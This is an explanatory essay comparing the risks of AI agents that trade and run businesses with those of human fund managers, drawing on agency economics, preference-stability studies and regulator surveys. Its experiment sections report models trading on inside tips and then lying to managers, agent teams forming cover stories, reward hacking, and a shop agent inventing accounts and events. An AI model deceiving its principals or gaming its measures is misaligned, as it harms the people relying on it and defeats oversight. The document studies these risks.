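# Do AI agents that trade and run firms pose different risks from human traders and managers?

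## What AI economic actors are and how their risks can be compared with people's

AI agents are software systems that plan and take actions towards a goal with little step-by-step human direction. Most today run on a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to predict the next word, then trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. An economic actor is anyone or anything that decides to buy, sell, price, hire, lend or invest. Until recently, economic actors were people, the firms they ran, and a narrow class of trading programs. Banks, merchants and private individuals now let AI agents make some economic decisions, and economists and regulators disagree about whether this creates new kinds of danger or speeds up existing ones.

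A fund manager might invest the pension savings of forty thousand teachers. The teachers are her principal, meaning the person or body she acts for, and the trustees who represent them have asked her for a good return over twenty years without undue risk. That instruction leaves nearly all her decisions open, including whether to invest in tobacco companies, what to do in a crash, and whether she may use a tip from a friend at a bank. She fills the gaps using the law, the habits of her profession and a fair guess at what would anger the trustees.

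She can still do harm. She may take reckless bets because her bonus gives her a share of the gains while the teachers bear all the losses. She may buy whatever the other managers are buying. She may finance a smelter that pollutes a town where nobody owns shares. Economists call this an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction. Audits, licences, dismissal and the criminal law exist partly because people in her position have done such things.

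Now suppose the trustees give her job to an AI agent. The money, the instruction and the markets stay the same. The agent reads company reports, works out a strategy and sends orders, and it too has to fill the gaps in what the trustees asked for. Whether it fills them as they would wish is a matter of alignment, the degree to which what an AI system pursues matches what its designers, users or people in general want. Writing for a handbook on the economics of AI, Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, point out that economists already know the shape of this difficulty. No contract can list every contingency for an employee, and no designer can write down a reward that covers every situation for a machine. AI agents optimise, they write, but "we cannot be sure what they are optimizing". (In the economics of contracts, "agent" means the human employee. Here "AI agent" always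 means the software, and "principal" covers whoever the software or the employee works for.)

### From written rules to general instructions

Computers have traded for decades. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) divides this history into three generations by how much of the work the machine does. In algorithmic finance, a person wrote a rule, such as to split a large order into small ones and sell one every few minutes, and a program carried it out. In machine-learning finance, programs found patterns in data and produced a number, such as a credit score or a volatility forecast, and a human decided what to do about it. In what Gong calls agentic finance, one system covers most of the path from information to action. It gathers data, reasons in steps, calls on other software, and proposes a trade with a risk estimate and an explanation. The generations overlap, and a single institution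 may use all three in the same workflow.

Gong's model keeps the proposal apart from the trade that actually happens. Slightly simplified, it reads

q = Λ(D; A, S)

where D is the agent's proposal, A is how far the agent can act without human approval, S is how well supervisors can see what it does and step in, and q is the action that reaches the market. The function Λ stands for approval rules, limits and other controls. Gong offers this as a skeleton for thinking and has not fitted it to data. It does bring out something that talk of "autonomous AI" tends to hide. Two funds can run the same agent, get the same recommendation and reach the market at quite different speeds, because one of them wants a signature first. Autonomy belongs to the arrangement around the software as much as to the software.

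AI agents can also be given broader instructions than earlier trading programs. Hadfield and Koh borrow an example from Mustafa Suleyman, now Microsoft's AI chief, of an instruction to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. An order-splitting program can't follow that instruction. To follow it, an AI agent has to pick products, find suppliers, set prices and strike deals with parties nobody named in advance. Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, said in her June 2026 speech *Agents of change* that the new systems can chain together sequences of actions on their own.

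The older software did only part of a fund manager's job, and when something went wrong, an investigator could look for the faulty rule and the person who wrote it. An AI agent can in principle do the whole job, with the discretion that makes human managers risky.

### How much firms and individuals have handed over

The best recent figures come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), a survey it ran with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates conduct in British finance. Of the 196 firms that responded, 105 answered the full questionnaire, which included detailed questions about agents. DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026) reports that 80% of those 105 firms had deployed AI agents and another 14% planned to within a year.

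Agents with more freedom were less widely used. While 80% used agents to support human decisions, 46% had agents that could act within preset rules, and 22% had agents that needed human approval only for certain actions. Only 2% had agents with broad autonomy, which could start and finish actions with little human involvement as they acted. Even counting plans for the coming year, no more than 9% expected to use agents for sensitive work such as executing trades, starting payments or approving customer outcomes.

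Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) cautions that these results describe the firms that took part, not the whole sector. The data are also self-reported. The 46% is hard to interpret because an agent that acts within preset rules may have almost no discretion or a great deal, depending on how loose the rules are. The 2% may well understate how much discretion these systems have. Firms also understand some of their systems poorly. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) notes that 77% relied on deep technical understanding for systems they had built themselves, against 24% for systems they had bought in.

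Big trading houses are cautious as well. JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI decide trades by itself, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), which draws on a Financial Times report. Hong Kong's securities regulator surveyed 20 large financial institutions and 78 of their local affiliates in July and August 2026. It found that 30% were using AI agents and 25% were piloting them, including for some trading-related work, according to HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業* (2026).

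In an April 2026 CNA commentary, *I built an AI trading platform in six days. That’s terrifying*, a hydrologist in Calgary who had never traded anything describes building a trading system with a commercial AI coding tool. The system reads news and social media, uses a language model to estimate probabilities, decides how much to stake, and trades around the clock without supervision on Polymarket and Kalshi, sites where people bet on the outcome of events. Unlike a regulated firm, its owner has no compliance department, no capital requirement and no duty to report to anyone. The commentary also repeats claims that 14 of Polymarket's 20 most profitable accounts are bots and that AI agents operate over 30% of its wallets. These figures are second-hand, "bot" can include a simple script, and a count of wallets does not measure how much money is involved. The hydrologist's own case is better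 evidence, but only of how easy it has become to build such a system.

A survey of regulated firms cannot cover people like this. The 2% figure comes from the most closely watched part of the economy, and agents have the most freedom where oversight is weakest. The low figure also means that hardly anyone has yet observed an AI agent doing a fund manager's whole job with real money at an institution, so much of the evidence has to come from experiments and small ventures. In a Reuters report that CNA ran as *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*, Breeden said that trading firms mostly used autonomous AI for lower-risk operational tasks but that this could change quickly.

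### Difference in degree and difference in kind

A fair comparison looks at an AI agent and a person in the same role, such as fund manager. Their risks differ in degree if the AI agent causes the same harm in the same way, but the harm is larger, faster or more frequent, so existing remedies still work if strengthened. Their risks differ in kind if the AI agent causes harm in a way that human actors do not, or if the harm removes what existing remedies rely on.

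A manager who misjudges a company's debts may overpay for its shares, and an AI agent could make the same mistake about three hundred companies in a morning. The agent would lose more money, but a cap on the size of each holding and a second check would help in both cases, with a tighter cap for the agent. Broken contracts are harder to deal with. A client cheated by a manager can look up the manager's name, licence and record, and sue. Hadfield and Koh observe that AI agents have no comparable system of identity and registration, so the client can't use the usual remedy against an agent unless the law makes a person or company answerable for it.

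If an AI risk differs in kind from human risks only because a remedy is missing, the difference may be temporary. A country could close part of the gap by requiring every trading agent to register under a named owner, but harms that arise in a new way would remain. Speed also makes it harder to tell a difference in kind from one of degree. Investors have always rushed to sell at the same time, but when this happens in minutes rather than weeks, officials have no time to meet.

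An AI agent also has to be compared with a person who works under similar supervision. The hydrologist's bot looks lawless beside a licensed pension manager, but most of that contrast comes from supervision and would remain if a person were placing the bets. The bot should instead be compared with an amateur trading from home, who has no compliance department either. Unlike the amateur, the bot runs around the clock, and someone with no experience could build it in under a week.

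### The parity objection

The parity objection to worries about AI agents is that people already behave in the same ways. Human fund managers have their own aims, misread instructions, follow the crowd and sometimes break the law, yet society lets them manage money. An argument against AI agents on these grounds would also apply to human managers and the corporations that employ them, so it proves too much.

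Some regulators hold a version of this view. Jonathan Hall, an outgoing member of the Bank of England committee that watches for threats to the financial system, gave a speech on AI agents in finance in November 2026. According to Legal 500's summary, he said that neither delegation nor misalignment between principal and agent was new, and he asked for good governance and compliance with current regulations without advocating new ones. Four British regulators had taken a similar position on 30 October, saying that an agent's autonomy does not reduce the responsibility of the organisation that deploys it. Jakubowski (2026), in *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*, reports that Hall nevertheless warned that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten liquidity, the ease with which traders can buy and sell.

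In June, Breeden had been less confident that the old rules would be enough. "Our frameworks were not built to contemplate autonomous agents," she said in the speech that CNA carried, adding that having a human in the loop for every action was unlikely to be realistic. The Business Times' *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns* reports that she also asked whether "technology-agnostic" regulation remains sufficient. Such regulation imposes the same duties whether a person or a machine does the job. It roughly puts the parity objection into policy, and it should work as long as the differences are ones of degree.

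The objection defeats any argument that rests only on a flaw AI agents share with people. It leaves open whether remedies that work for people would also work for agents, and it does little to ease concerns about scale, since ten thousand agents, each as reckless as one bad fund manager, would be a serious problem. *The Mills Review*, published by the FCA in July 2026, anticipates a shift from harm within a single firm towards system-wide harm as firms and consumers delegate more.

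### Hadfield and Koh against relabelling

Economists face the same issue when deciding whether their models of self-interested people in markets also apply to AI. They could perhaps keep the equations and replace "consumer" or "manager" with "AI agent". Hadfield and Koh explain why this is tempting. Engineers build AI systems to achieve objectives with the information and actions available, which is how economics textbooks already describe people. Several experiments have found that language models choose as though they maximised expected utility, which means picking the option with the highest average value when each possible outcome is weighted by its probability. Where the models depart from textbook behaviour, they may do so much as humans do, since they learned from text that includes economics textbooks.

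Hadfield and Koh nonetheless reject simple relabelling, for four reasons of unequal strength. The first is how little anyone knows about these systems. Other researchers have challenged the idea that language models have stable preferences that users can steer, and few have studied whether the models hold stable beliefs or revise them sensibly. Hadfield and Koh add that the top model of 2024, GPT-4 Turbo, did only 33% better than guessing on tests of strategic economic reasoning, and that in work from 2025 almost all models barely beat guessing at profit-maximisation problems. Those scores are out of date. Today's agents are far more capable, so a case for AI risk should not rest on their being bad at economics. The doubt about stable preferences is still relevant, because a more capable model does not necessarily have more stable preferences.

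One of their reasons is that AI is progressing quickly, so what economists learn about one generation of models may not hold for the next. This is a reason to doubt alarming findings as much as reassuring ones. The trustees can judge a manager on fifteen years of results because she is still more or less the same person, but if a supplier replaced an agent's underlying model last month, a different model produced the agent's earlier results.

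Hadfield and Koh also argue that even slight differences between humans and AI agents can grow once many of them respond to one another and the market settles into an equilibrium, a state in which nobody gains by changing course alone. An agent might behave like an ordinary fund manager in every test it takes by itself, yet a market full of such agents might behave unlike any market of people. This is probably the most durable of their reasons, because it would hold even if agents came to resemble people quite closely. The difference could run in either direction, so a market of agents could turn out calmer than a market of people.

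The remaining reason is opacity. An agent may be pursuing a different goal from the one its designers intended, and they cannot simply look inside and check. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published in November, cites recent incidents as further illustration of how hard it is to align and control both single agents and groups of them. Hadfield and Koh give the example of an experiment by Betley and colleagues, in which a language model received extra training to slip security holes into the code that users asked for. The model then also suggested that a user with marital troubles try hiring an assassin. Few employers would expect a human programmer who sabotages a client's software to give such advice as well. Employers have learned which faults tend to occur together in people, and job references rely on that knowledge. Training can give a model combinations of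 faults that nobody would think to look for. This may be a new route to harm, though the researchers had altered the model on purpose and it was not running a fund.

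## How an instruction to make money goes wrong with a manager and with an AI agent

An owner who hires a manager hands over decisions to someone with interests of her own, which creates what economists call the principal-agent problem. In *Theory of the Firm*, Jensen and Meckling (1976) worked out its costs through the case of an owner who runs her own company and then sells some of the shares. While she owns everything, a dollar of company money spent on thicker carpets costs her a dollar. Once outsiders hold 5% of the shares, the same dollar costs her only 95 cents, so she buys a little more carpet. The smaller her stake, the less she pays for such comforts. Jensen and Meckling's list of them includes buying supplies from friends and having "a larger than optimal computer to play with". They thought that lack of effort probably did more damage than these comforts. A manager who keeps only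 a small part of the gains may stop looking for profitable new ventures, because finding them is tiring and learning to run them is worrying.

Owners can pay for monitoring, such as audits and budget limits. Managers can pay for what Jensen and Meckling call bonding, a guarantee that they will behave well or that the owner will be compensated if they don't. Agency costs are the sum of monitoring costs, bonding costs and the loss that remains despite both. Investors who foresee these costs will offer less for the shares, so the owner who sells them bears the costs and has her own reason to accept an audit.

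Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, showed why paying a manager for results can backfire when the job has several parts and the employer can measure only some of them. If a school pays teachers by their pupils' test scores, the teachers have reason to drill whatever the tests cover and neglect curiosity and clear writing. In a case from 1989, a ninth-grade teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, gave her geography classes answers to the statewide tests to improve her own rating. In their model, the case for rewarding any one activity weakens as the activities that compete with it for attention become harder to measure. Sometimes a flat wage is best even though the employer can measure part of the output well. This may be why a newspaper pays freelancers by the word but pays staff reporters a salary.

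Similarly, the trustees of a pension fund can precisely measure a fund manager's return this year, but it may take them a decade to learn how much risk she took to get it.

### Why nobody can write the instruction out in full

The trustees might try to list everything they care about. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) illustrates the difficulty with a contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. It looks complete but has no term for a hurricane that wipes out the crop, or for peas that arrive rotten. People leave such gaps because they can't imagine every case, because drafting takes time, and because a court could not verify some of the facts a fuller contract would depend on. They also leave gaps deliberately, expecting to renegotiate once they know more.

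Designers of AI systems leave gaps for much the same reasons. In reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error, the designer writes a reward function that puts a value on each action in each situation, and the system learns to choose actions that score well. When OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing video game, the system learned to collect them by circling a group of targets and didn't finish the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call misspecified rewards "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". They also apply Holmstrom and Milgrom's lesson to machines. A designer who thinks of fetching coffee as one task has set two, fetching the coffee and not hurting anyone in the break room, but has rewarded only the first. With a self-driving car, it may be wise to weaken the reward for speed, which is easy to measure, so that it doesn't outweigh a much less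 reliable reward for cooperating with other drivers.

An AI system can go wrong by doing exactly what its reward favours, whereas a manager goes wrong because she has aims of her own, and her pay has to pull her towards the owner's. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield start from what seems a large advantage of AI systems, which is that they have, in principle, only the goal their designer gave them. This advantage fails because the system pursues the reward as written. Wherever that reward departs from what the designer wanted, designer and system work against each other, much as an owner and a manager might.

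Gaps can arise at more points in an AI agent built on a language model than in the boat-racing system. Hadfield and Koh describe how developers adjust the model to earn approval from human raters or to fit a list of principles, and how companies often add hidden instructions. By the time the trustees type "earn a good return", several other parties have already influenced how the agent will act on those words.

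### A small model of gaming

Suppose that an actor, human or AI, gains one unit of reward for each million dollars of measured profit and can inflate that measure. A fund manager could do this by selling insurance against a market crash. The premiums count as profit every quarter, and the losses come after she has collected her bonus. Let g be the profit she adds in this way, in millions, which eventually costs the fund 2g. Gaming the measure also harms her personally, through a bad conscience, fear or damage to her reputation. Let that harm be k·g²/2, where k sets how quickly it grows, so that a little gaming harms her only slightly and each further million adds more harm than the last.

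She chooses g to make

g − k·g²/2

as large as possible. A little more gaming brings in one unit of reward per million and adds k·g to her private cost, so she stops where k·g = 1, which gives g = 1/k. The fund loses 2/k. If k = 2, she games by half a million and the fund loses 1 million. If k = 0.2, she games by 5 million and the fund loses 10 million.

The manager and the AI agent have the same contract, the same measure and the same desire for profit. They differ only in k, their reluctance to cheat. That difference alone can make one do ten times as much damage as the other, so the parity objection that people chase profit too does not show that the risks are equal.

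Holmstrom and Milgrom's remedy, weakening the bonus, reduces gaming only if the actor has some private reluctance to game. In the model, an actor paid a fraction a of measured profit chooses g = a/k, so halving the bonus halves the gaming (and probably reduces honest effort somewhat). But if k is zero, any bonus above zero makes it worth gaming as much as circumstances allow.

Nobody has measured k for fund managers or for AI agents, and the model leaves out the chance that someone notices and steps in. The model is useful because it shifts attention from what an actor is told to maximise to what restrains the actor.

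### What holds people back, and what might hold back an AI agent

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield imagine a worker who is paid per box to carry boxes across a room. When she finds a vase in her path, she walks around it, even though her contract doesn't mention vases. If she broke it, she might have to pay for it, lose her job or feel ashamed. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will ignore the vase. The worker reads her contract as if it included unwritten terms, because she knows what the people around her would condemn. She also knows they wouldn't blame her for breaking the vase if the boxes held equipment that doctors urgently needed for trauma patients.

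To match her, an AI system would have to predict what a community would condemn and treat that condemnation as a reason not to act. AI systems have become much better at prediction since 2018. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which crowdworkers wrote a few lines about the online tasks they liked. One liked games and puzzles and refused to record audio. A language model could easily use that description to rank new tasks for the worker, and could reasonably infer that the worker would dislike recording video too. A current model would almost certainly predict that people would care about the vase.

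The term k stands for counting the prediction against an action, which is separate from making the prediction. A model might explain very well why selling crash insurance betrays the teachers whose pensions it manages, and still sell the insurance if training has given the quarterly figure more weight. People have several sources of reluctance that back one another up. A manager who feels no guilt may still fear dismissal, and if she doesn't, she may care what her old colleagues think of her. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield thought that external penalties would be difficult to carry over to machines, and proposed building in something like guilt, so that the system registers a loss whenever it predicts that people would judge an action wrong.

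Inconvenience also restrains people. A manager who disguises a loss has to work late and may need an accomplice. Shahidi and colleagues observe that AI agents can persist through repeated failures far more easily than people can. The same persistence that helps an agent find a plumber would help it just as much in finding a loophole.

An AI agent is less likely than a manager to shirk or enrich itself. It has no use for a luxurious office, no friends to buy supplies from and no wish for an easier week, so the conflicts that Jensen and Meckling analysed hardly arise. But the companies behind it may be tempted instead. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) points out that a company deploying an AI agent could give it secret instructions that conflict with the user's. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) explains that an agent in law owes the principal loyalty and must put the principal's interests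 ahead of her own, so a manager who took secret orders from a broker would plainly breach her duty. Software owes no such duty, because the standard American summary of agency law, which *Governing AI Agents* (2025) quotes, treats computer programs as "instrumentalities of the persons who use them".

A manager's aims other than profit can be bad for the owners but good for other people. Jensen and Meckling list carpets, charitable giving, and the affection and respect of employees among the things a manager may buy with the owners' money. By their definition, a manager who refuses to finance a polluting smelter because she couldn't face the people living beside it has imposed an agency cost on the investors, though those people would not consider her refusal a loss. Because she wants things other than profit, she stops pursuing it at some point, and outsiders often benefit.

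An AI agent trained only on profit would lack that restraint. Developers do train their models to avoid harm, which can restore some of it, but *AI Agents and the Law* considers it a breach of loyalty when a developer's idea of harmlessness deprives the user of a benefit. It recommends training agents to be loyal except where an action would break the law. Under that rule, an agent would finance a legal smelter that a manager with qualms might have turned down. Designers may have to give up some loyalty to the principal to get more safety for everyone else, or the reverse.

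### Whether language models have stable preferences

The trustees could plan around an AI agent's reluctance to cheat if they knew how strong it was and if it stayed the same from one situation to the next. Researchers disagree about whether language models' priorities are that consistent.

The evidence for stability comes mainly from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025). They had models choose between many pairs of outcomes and found the choices consistent enough for a utility function, which places outcomes on a single scale of value, to describe them. Larger models' choices fitted this description better. If this is right, an AI agent has something like a character, which a patient tester could learn.

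In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested the claim more strictly. Someone who prefers A to B should normally also prefer an improved version of A to B. The researchers wrote seven versions of each of 100 statements, ranked from worst to best, and had models choose between each version and 30 other statements, 20 times each. A coherent model should choose a better version at least as often as a worse one against the same alternative. Across 16 model configurations, choices kept that order in 59.5% of cases on average, ranging from 10.1% for a model that had received only its initial training on text to 80.1% for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 with reasoning switched on. The models could tell which versions were better, since they picked the better one 97.3% of the time when they compared two versions of the same statement directly.

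Larger models weren't more coherent in this test, and GPT-5.4 Mini did better than the standard GPT-5.4. Reasoning before answering raised the scores of all three GPT-5.4 versions by between 17 and 33 percentage points, but lowered GLM-4.5's score from 79.5% to 70.7%. The test is strict, since a single small dip anywhere on a ladder counts as a failure. Most of the curves did rise overall. The results fit an agent whose priorities are roughly ordered but often reverse over small differences. That may be good enough for a pension fund in ordinary weeks, but if an agent reverses itself between two similar cases, its choice in a third is hard to predict.

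In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) varied the task a model was doing while it made choices. They collected more than 1.2 million choices from five models, some made with no stated task and others made while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. In one part of the study, which covered 50 outcomes including deaths averted, sums of money and the model's own shutdown, the overall ranking barely changed between contexts, but the rates at which a model would trade one outcome for another changed considerably. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest rate was 2.47 times the lowest, and the amount of money a model treated as equal to a human life varied by a factor of 1.89. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable of the five, was also the most sensitive to context, and writing a Reddit post changed how it ranked debts.

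In the gaming model, the fund's loss is 2/k, where k is the agent's reluctance to cheat. If k fell by a factor of 1.89 between the test and the trading floor, the loss would rise by the same factor, nearly doubling. This is only an illustration, because Trhlik and colleagues did not measure k or anything like it. The less typical pairs of outcomes are more worrying. For one pair in twenty, the trading rate varied more than 38-fold on average across the models, although such a ratio can become very large when one outcome has a value close to zero.

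Two narrower experiments support this. Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, offered eight models trade-offs over things such as shutdown, loss of computing power and leisure time. The models' choices depended reliably on how much was at stake in only 23 of 48 combinations of model and topic. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports how 30 models chose between short-term and long-term options. Several families of models often reversed their choice when the two options appeared in the opposite order, and the problem was worst at horizons of one to five years, which is about the period over which trustees often judge a manager.

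None of these experiments put an agent in charge of money or asked people the same questions, and people's choices also shift with wording. Trhlik and colleagues add that their method cannot separate a change in a model's priorities from a change in its guess about what the user expects. Some of that adjustment is desirable in an agent acting for someone else. A good manager takes less risk for pensioners than for a hedge fund, but she shouldn't take more risk because the trustees wrote to her in a chatty style. The experiments give some reason to fear that a language model might respond to details like that.

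### The more faithful agent, and the harder one to check

Critics sometimes understate the case for the AI agent. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model includes a special case in which the principal and the person hired share the same objective, and the principal gets the best possible result without incentive pay. Employers rarely find such a person, but Hadfield and Koh note that designers can, in principle, choose an AI agent's preferences quite flexibly. Trustees could also run copies of the agent through a thousand simulated market crashes before giving it any money, more tests than any manager would agree to take.

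Misunderstanding should also matter less as models improve, according to Shahidi and colleagues, leaving mainly the wishes that people can't put into words. How much people leave unsaid for this reason depends on the job. Someone selling a house can say in a sentence that they want a high price and a quick sale, while someone buying one may care about dozens of things, from the schools to the commute. The trustees are more like the buyer. Their instruction to "earn a good return without undue risk" is short, but they also have wishes about tobacco shares, crashes and tips from friends at banks.

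The case against the AI agent is that its faithfulness is harder to check than a manager's. Jensen and Meckling's owner bears the cost of her own carpets only because investors can estimate, without systematic error, how she will behave after the sale. Investors can do this because they have watched managers for centuries. Buyers of AI agents lack that experience, and Trhlik and colleagues conclude that a safety test in one setting gives limited assurance about another. Developers gain less from making a faithful agent if buyers can't tell it from an unfaithful one.

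Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that willingness to ask for human guidance might be a sign that an AI system is well aligned, because a badly aligned system loses more from correction, since people will change more of what it does. They acknowledge that a system could ask often about matters where it expects to lose nothing and stay quiet about the rest. Human managers do this too, and experienced boards watch for it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also consider more advanced systems that might withhold information to stop people from rewriting their rewards, in which case the agent's own reports would be poor evidence.

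The gaming model shows why this uncertainty is expensive. Suppose the trustees know that their manager has k = 2, so gaming will cost them 1 million. The AI agent is equally likely to have k = 20 or k = 0.2, and they can't find out which. Its average k is 10.1, about five times the manager's, so on average it is much more scrupulous. But it would cost them either 0.1 million or 10 million, so the expected loss is 5.05 million, about five times the loss with the manager. However scrupulous the good agent is, it can't save the trustees more than the 1 million they would lose with the manager, while the bad one can cost them another 9 million. They would do better to pay for tests that rule out the bad agent than to choose the agent with the best average score.

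## How AI agents have behaved when trading and running businesses

Researchers have watched AI agents manage simulated portfolios, run small shops with real customers and haggle over items ranging from houses to ping-pong balls. They have rarely given people the same tasks, so most comparisons with human managers rely on separate evidence about people.

### Trading on a tip

*Large Language Models Can Strategically Deceive Their Users When Put Under Pressure* (Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn, 2023) describes the best-known trading experiment, in which GPT-4, now several generations old, played an investment manager at a simulated firm that needed better results. The model received an inside tip, traded on it, and left the tip out when it reported the trade to its manager. Shkolnikov (2026) notes in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* that the prompt never directly told the model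 to lie, and that the wording of its instructions substantially changed how often it made the trade.

*When Agents Collude* (Onyame, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer version of this experiment. An agent sees a public recommendation to hold a stock, along with private news of an imminent merger. It decides whether to trade and explains its decision in a report. Its manager then asks it directly whether it knew about the merger. The researchers tested seven models from the Llama, Gemma and DeepSeek families under four sets of instructions, from ethical to ruthless. They also varied the pressure, for example by threatening the organisation's survival or changing the risk of getting caught. They ran each combination 100 times, for a total of 14,000 runs with agents working alone.

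Those agents traded on the tip in 35.4% of runs. In 90.8% of those runs, they hid or misrepresented the reason in their report, and in 96.5% of the runs with a deceptive report, they continued the deception when the manager asked. In one example, Llama 3.1 70B wrote in its private reasoning that the tip had prompted the trade and that it needed to give a deceptive reply. It then told the manager that its algorithms had spotted strong potential in the company.

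In 31% of runs overall, the agent made the trade and was still lying about it at the end. That average covers very different instructions, and the rate was 60% when the instructions were ruthless. The models are also much weaker than the best ones now on sale, so the average is a poor guide to how a leading model would behave when managing a pension fund.

Sharing the job among several agents made the results worse. One agent gathered information, another recommended a strategy, and a third made the decision and reported it. These teams traded on the tip in 68.2% of runs, nearly twice the rate for single agents, and some developed shared cover stories. When the organisation's survival was at stake, the gap in deception between teams and single agents was 71 percentage points under ethical instructions and 19 under ruthless ones. A human firm might add a second person to a decision as a safeguard,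 but in this experiment adding agents mostly gave the tip more chances to influence the decision.

The researchers reduced lying by training the models further, and trustees have no comparable way to retrain a human fund manager. Training on general examples of honesty, none of them about insider trading, cut the share of single-agent runs that ended in sustained lying from 31% to 16%. A further stage, in which a small model trained for honesty guided each student model's choice of words, cut it to 6%.

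Shkolnikov doubts that experiments like these show an intention to deceive. He imagines a program that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. The program will trade and deny it a quarter of the time, but only by chance, not in order to mislead anyone. To show that a model lies for advantage, a researcher would also have to check how often it confesses to a trade it never made. Shkolnikov adds that the prompt in the 2023 experiment supplied both the role and the goal, like handing someone a misleading script to read aloud.

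Even if the agents were following a script, they may behave the same way in real use, because a firm that deploys a trading agent also gives it a role, a target and some pressure. Shkolnikov accepts that such behaviour can do harm whatever produces it, and for the teachers whose pensions are at stake, a false report from a role-playing model is as bad as any other. His objection matters more for choosing a remedy, because if the behaviour comes largely from the role, better instructions should reduce it. They did so for agents working alone. Below, "lying" describes what an agent wrote, whatever the cause.

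### How often people in finance cheat

The merger experiment had no human participants, so nobody knows how many fund managers would have used the tip. The best-known test of honesty in banking involved smaller stakes and no crime. In *Business Culture and Dishonesty in the Banking Industry*, Cohn, Fehr and Maréchal (2014) asked 128 employees of a large international bank to toss a coin ten times in private and report the results. Each winning toss was worth about $20. Employees who had just answered questions about their leisure time reported winning 51.6% of tosses, close to chance, while those who had just answered questions about their jobs reported 58.2%, which implies they misreported roughly one losing toss in six. When Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo (2019) repeated the experiment with bankers in other regions, they did not find that thinking about work made people less honest.

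The bankers' rate of one losing toss in six and the AI agents' rate of 35% of runs are not directly comparable, so they don't show that AI agents cheat twice as much. A banker who falsely reports a winning toss gains $20 and breaks no law, but she also faces no threat to her employer and no boss telling her to be ruthless.

Real traders have gone much further than the simulated agents. In 1992, Nick Leeson, who traded for the British bank Barings in Singapore, began hiding losses in an account numbered 88888. He also ran the office that should have checked his trades, and he forged documents when auditors asked questions. By early 1995 he had lost £827 million, and the bank collapsed. Like the agents, he concealed the truth in his reports and stuck to his story under questioning, but he kept it up for over two years against people who could investigate, whereas the agents had to deceive one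 manager for a few messages. Leeson's case shows that people can do this, but not how many would.

### A shop in an office lunchroom

The first agents to run real shops mostly failed in less sinister ways. In early 2025, Anthropic put its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 in charge of a shop in its San Francisco office, working with Andon Labs, a company that tests the safety of AI agents. The shop was a small refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and answered customers' messages, while Andon Labs staff did the physical work and played the wholesaler.

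Claudius found suppliers quickly, including two for a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, and refused requests for harmful goods, but it ran the shop badly. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. It told customers to send money to a payment account it had made up. It bought many tungsten cubes, which had become popular in the office, and sold them at a loss. An employee questioned the staff discount because nearly all the customers were staff. Claudius praised the point and announced an end to discount codes, but was offering them again within days.

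At the end of March, Claudius also described a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who did not exist, claimed to have signed a contract in person at the home address of the cartoon family the Simpsons, and told customers that it would deliver their orders wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Anthropic could not establish what triggered this behavior. Anthropic judged that the agent ran the shop worse than a human manager would, but it did not test a person in the same job.

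In the second phase, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), newer models took over, first Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5, with better tools such as customer records and an inventory list that showed what each item had cost. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London. One of the most useful changes was requiring Claudius to research a new product's price and delivery time before quoting them, a safeguard similar to the checklists human firms use.

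Giving Claudius a boss worked less well. Anthropic appointed a second agent, named Seymour Cash, as chief executive of the business. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But Cash tripled refunds, doubled store credits, and approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Some nights the two agents exchanged messages about "eternal transcendence" for hours. Anthropic thought Cash shared many of Claudius's blind spots because both ran on the same model. A human manager is useful partly because she notices things her staff miss.

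Staff kept finding ways to trick the shop. One asked for a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed now, and both agents were ready to sign until a colleague told them about a 1958 American law that bans onion futures. Most human shopkeepers have probably never heard of that law either, but they would be more likely to know the minimum wage, which Claudius undercut when it tried to hire a security guard at $10 an hour. Claudius also announced that a customer had become chief executive after a muddled vote about what to call the chief executive, a mistake a human shopkeeper would be unlikely to make. It was supposed to make a profit, but much of the time it behaved as though it were seeking approval. Anthropic traced many of these problems to the models' training to be helpful, which led them to treat customers as a friend would.

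### From confusion to hard dealing

Simulations let researchers run the same business many times. In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) gave models $500 to run a simulated vending machine, for which they paid a fee of $2 a day. The agent had to email suppliers, set prices and get the machine restocked, over up to 2,000 messages. The difficulty is in keeping all of these individually easy tasks going for months.

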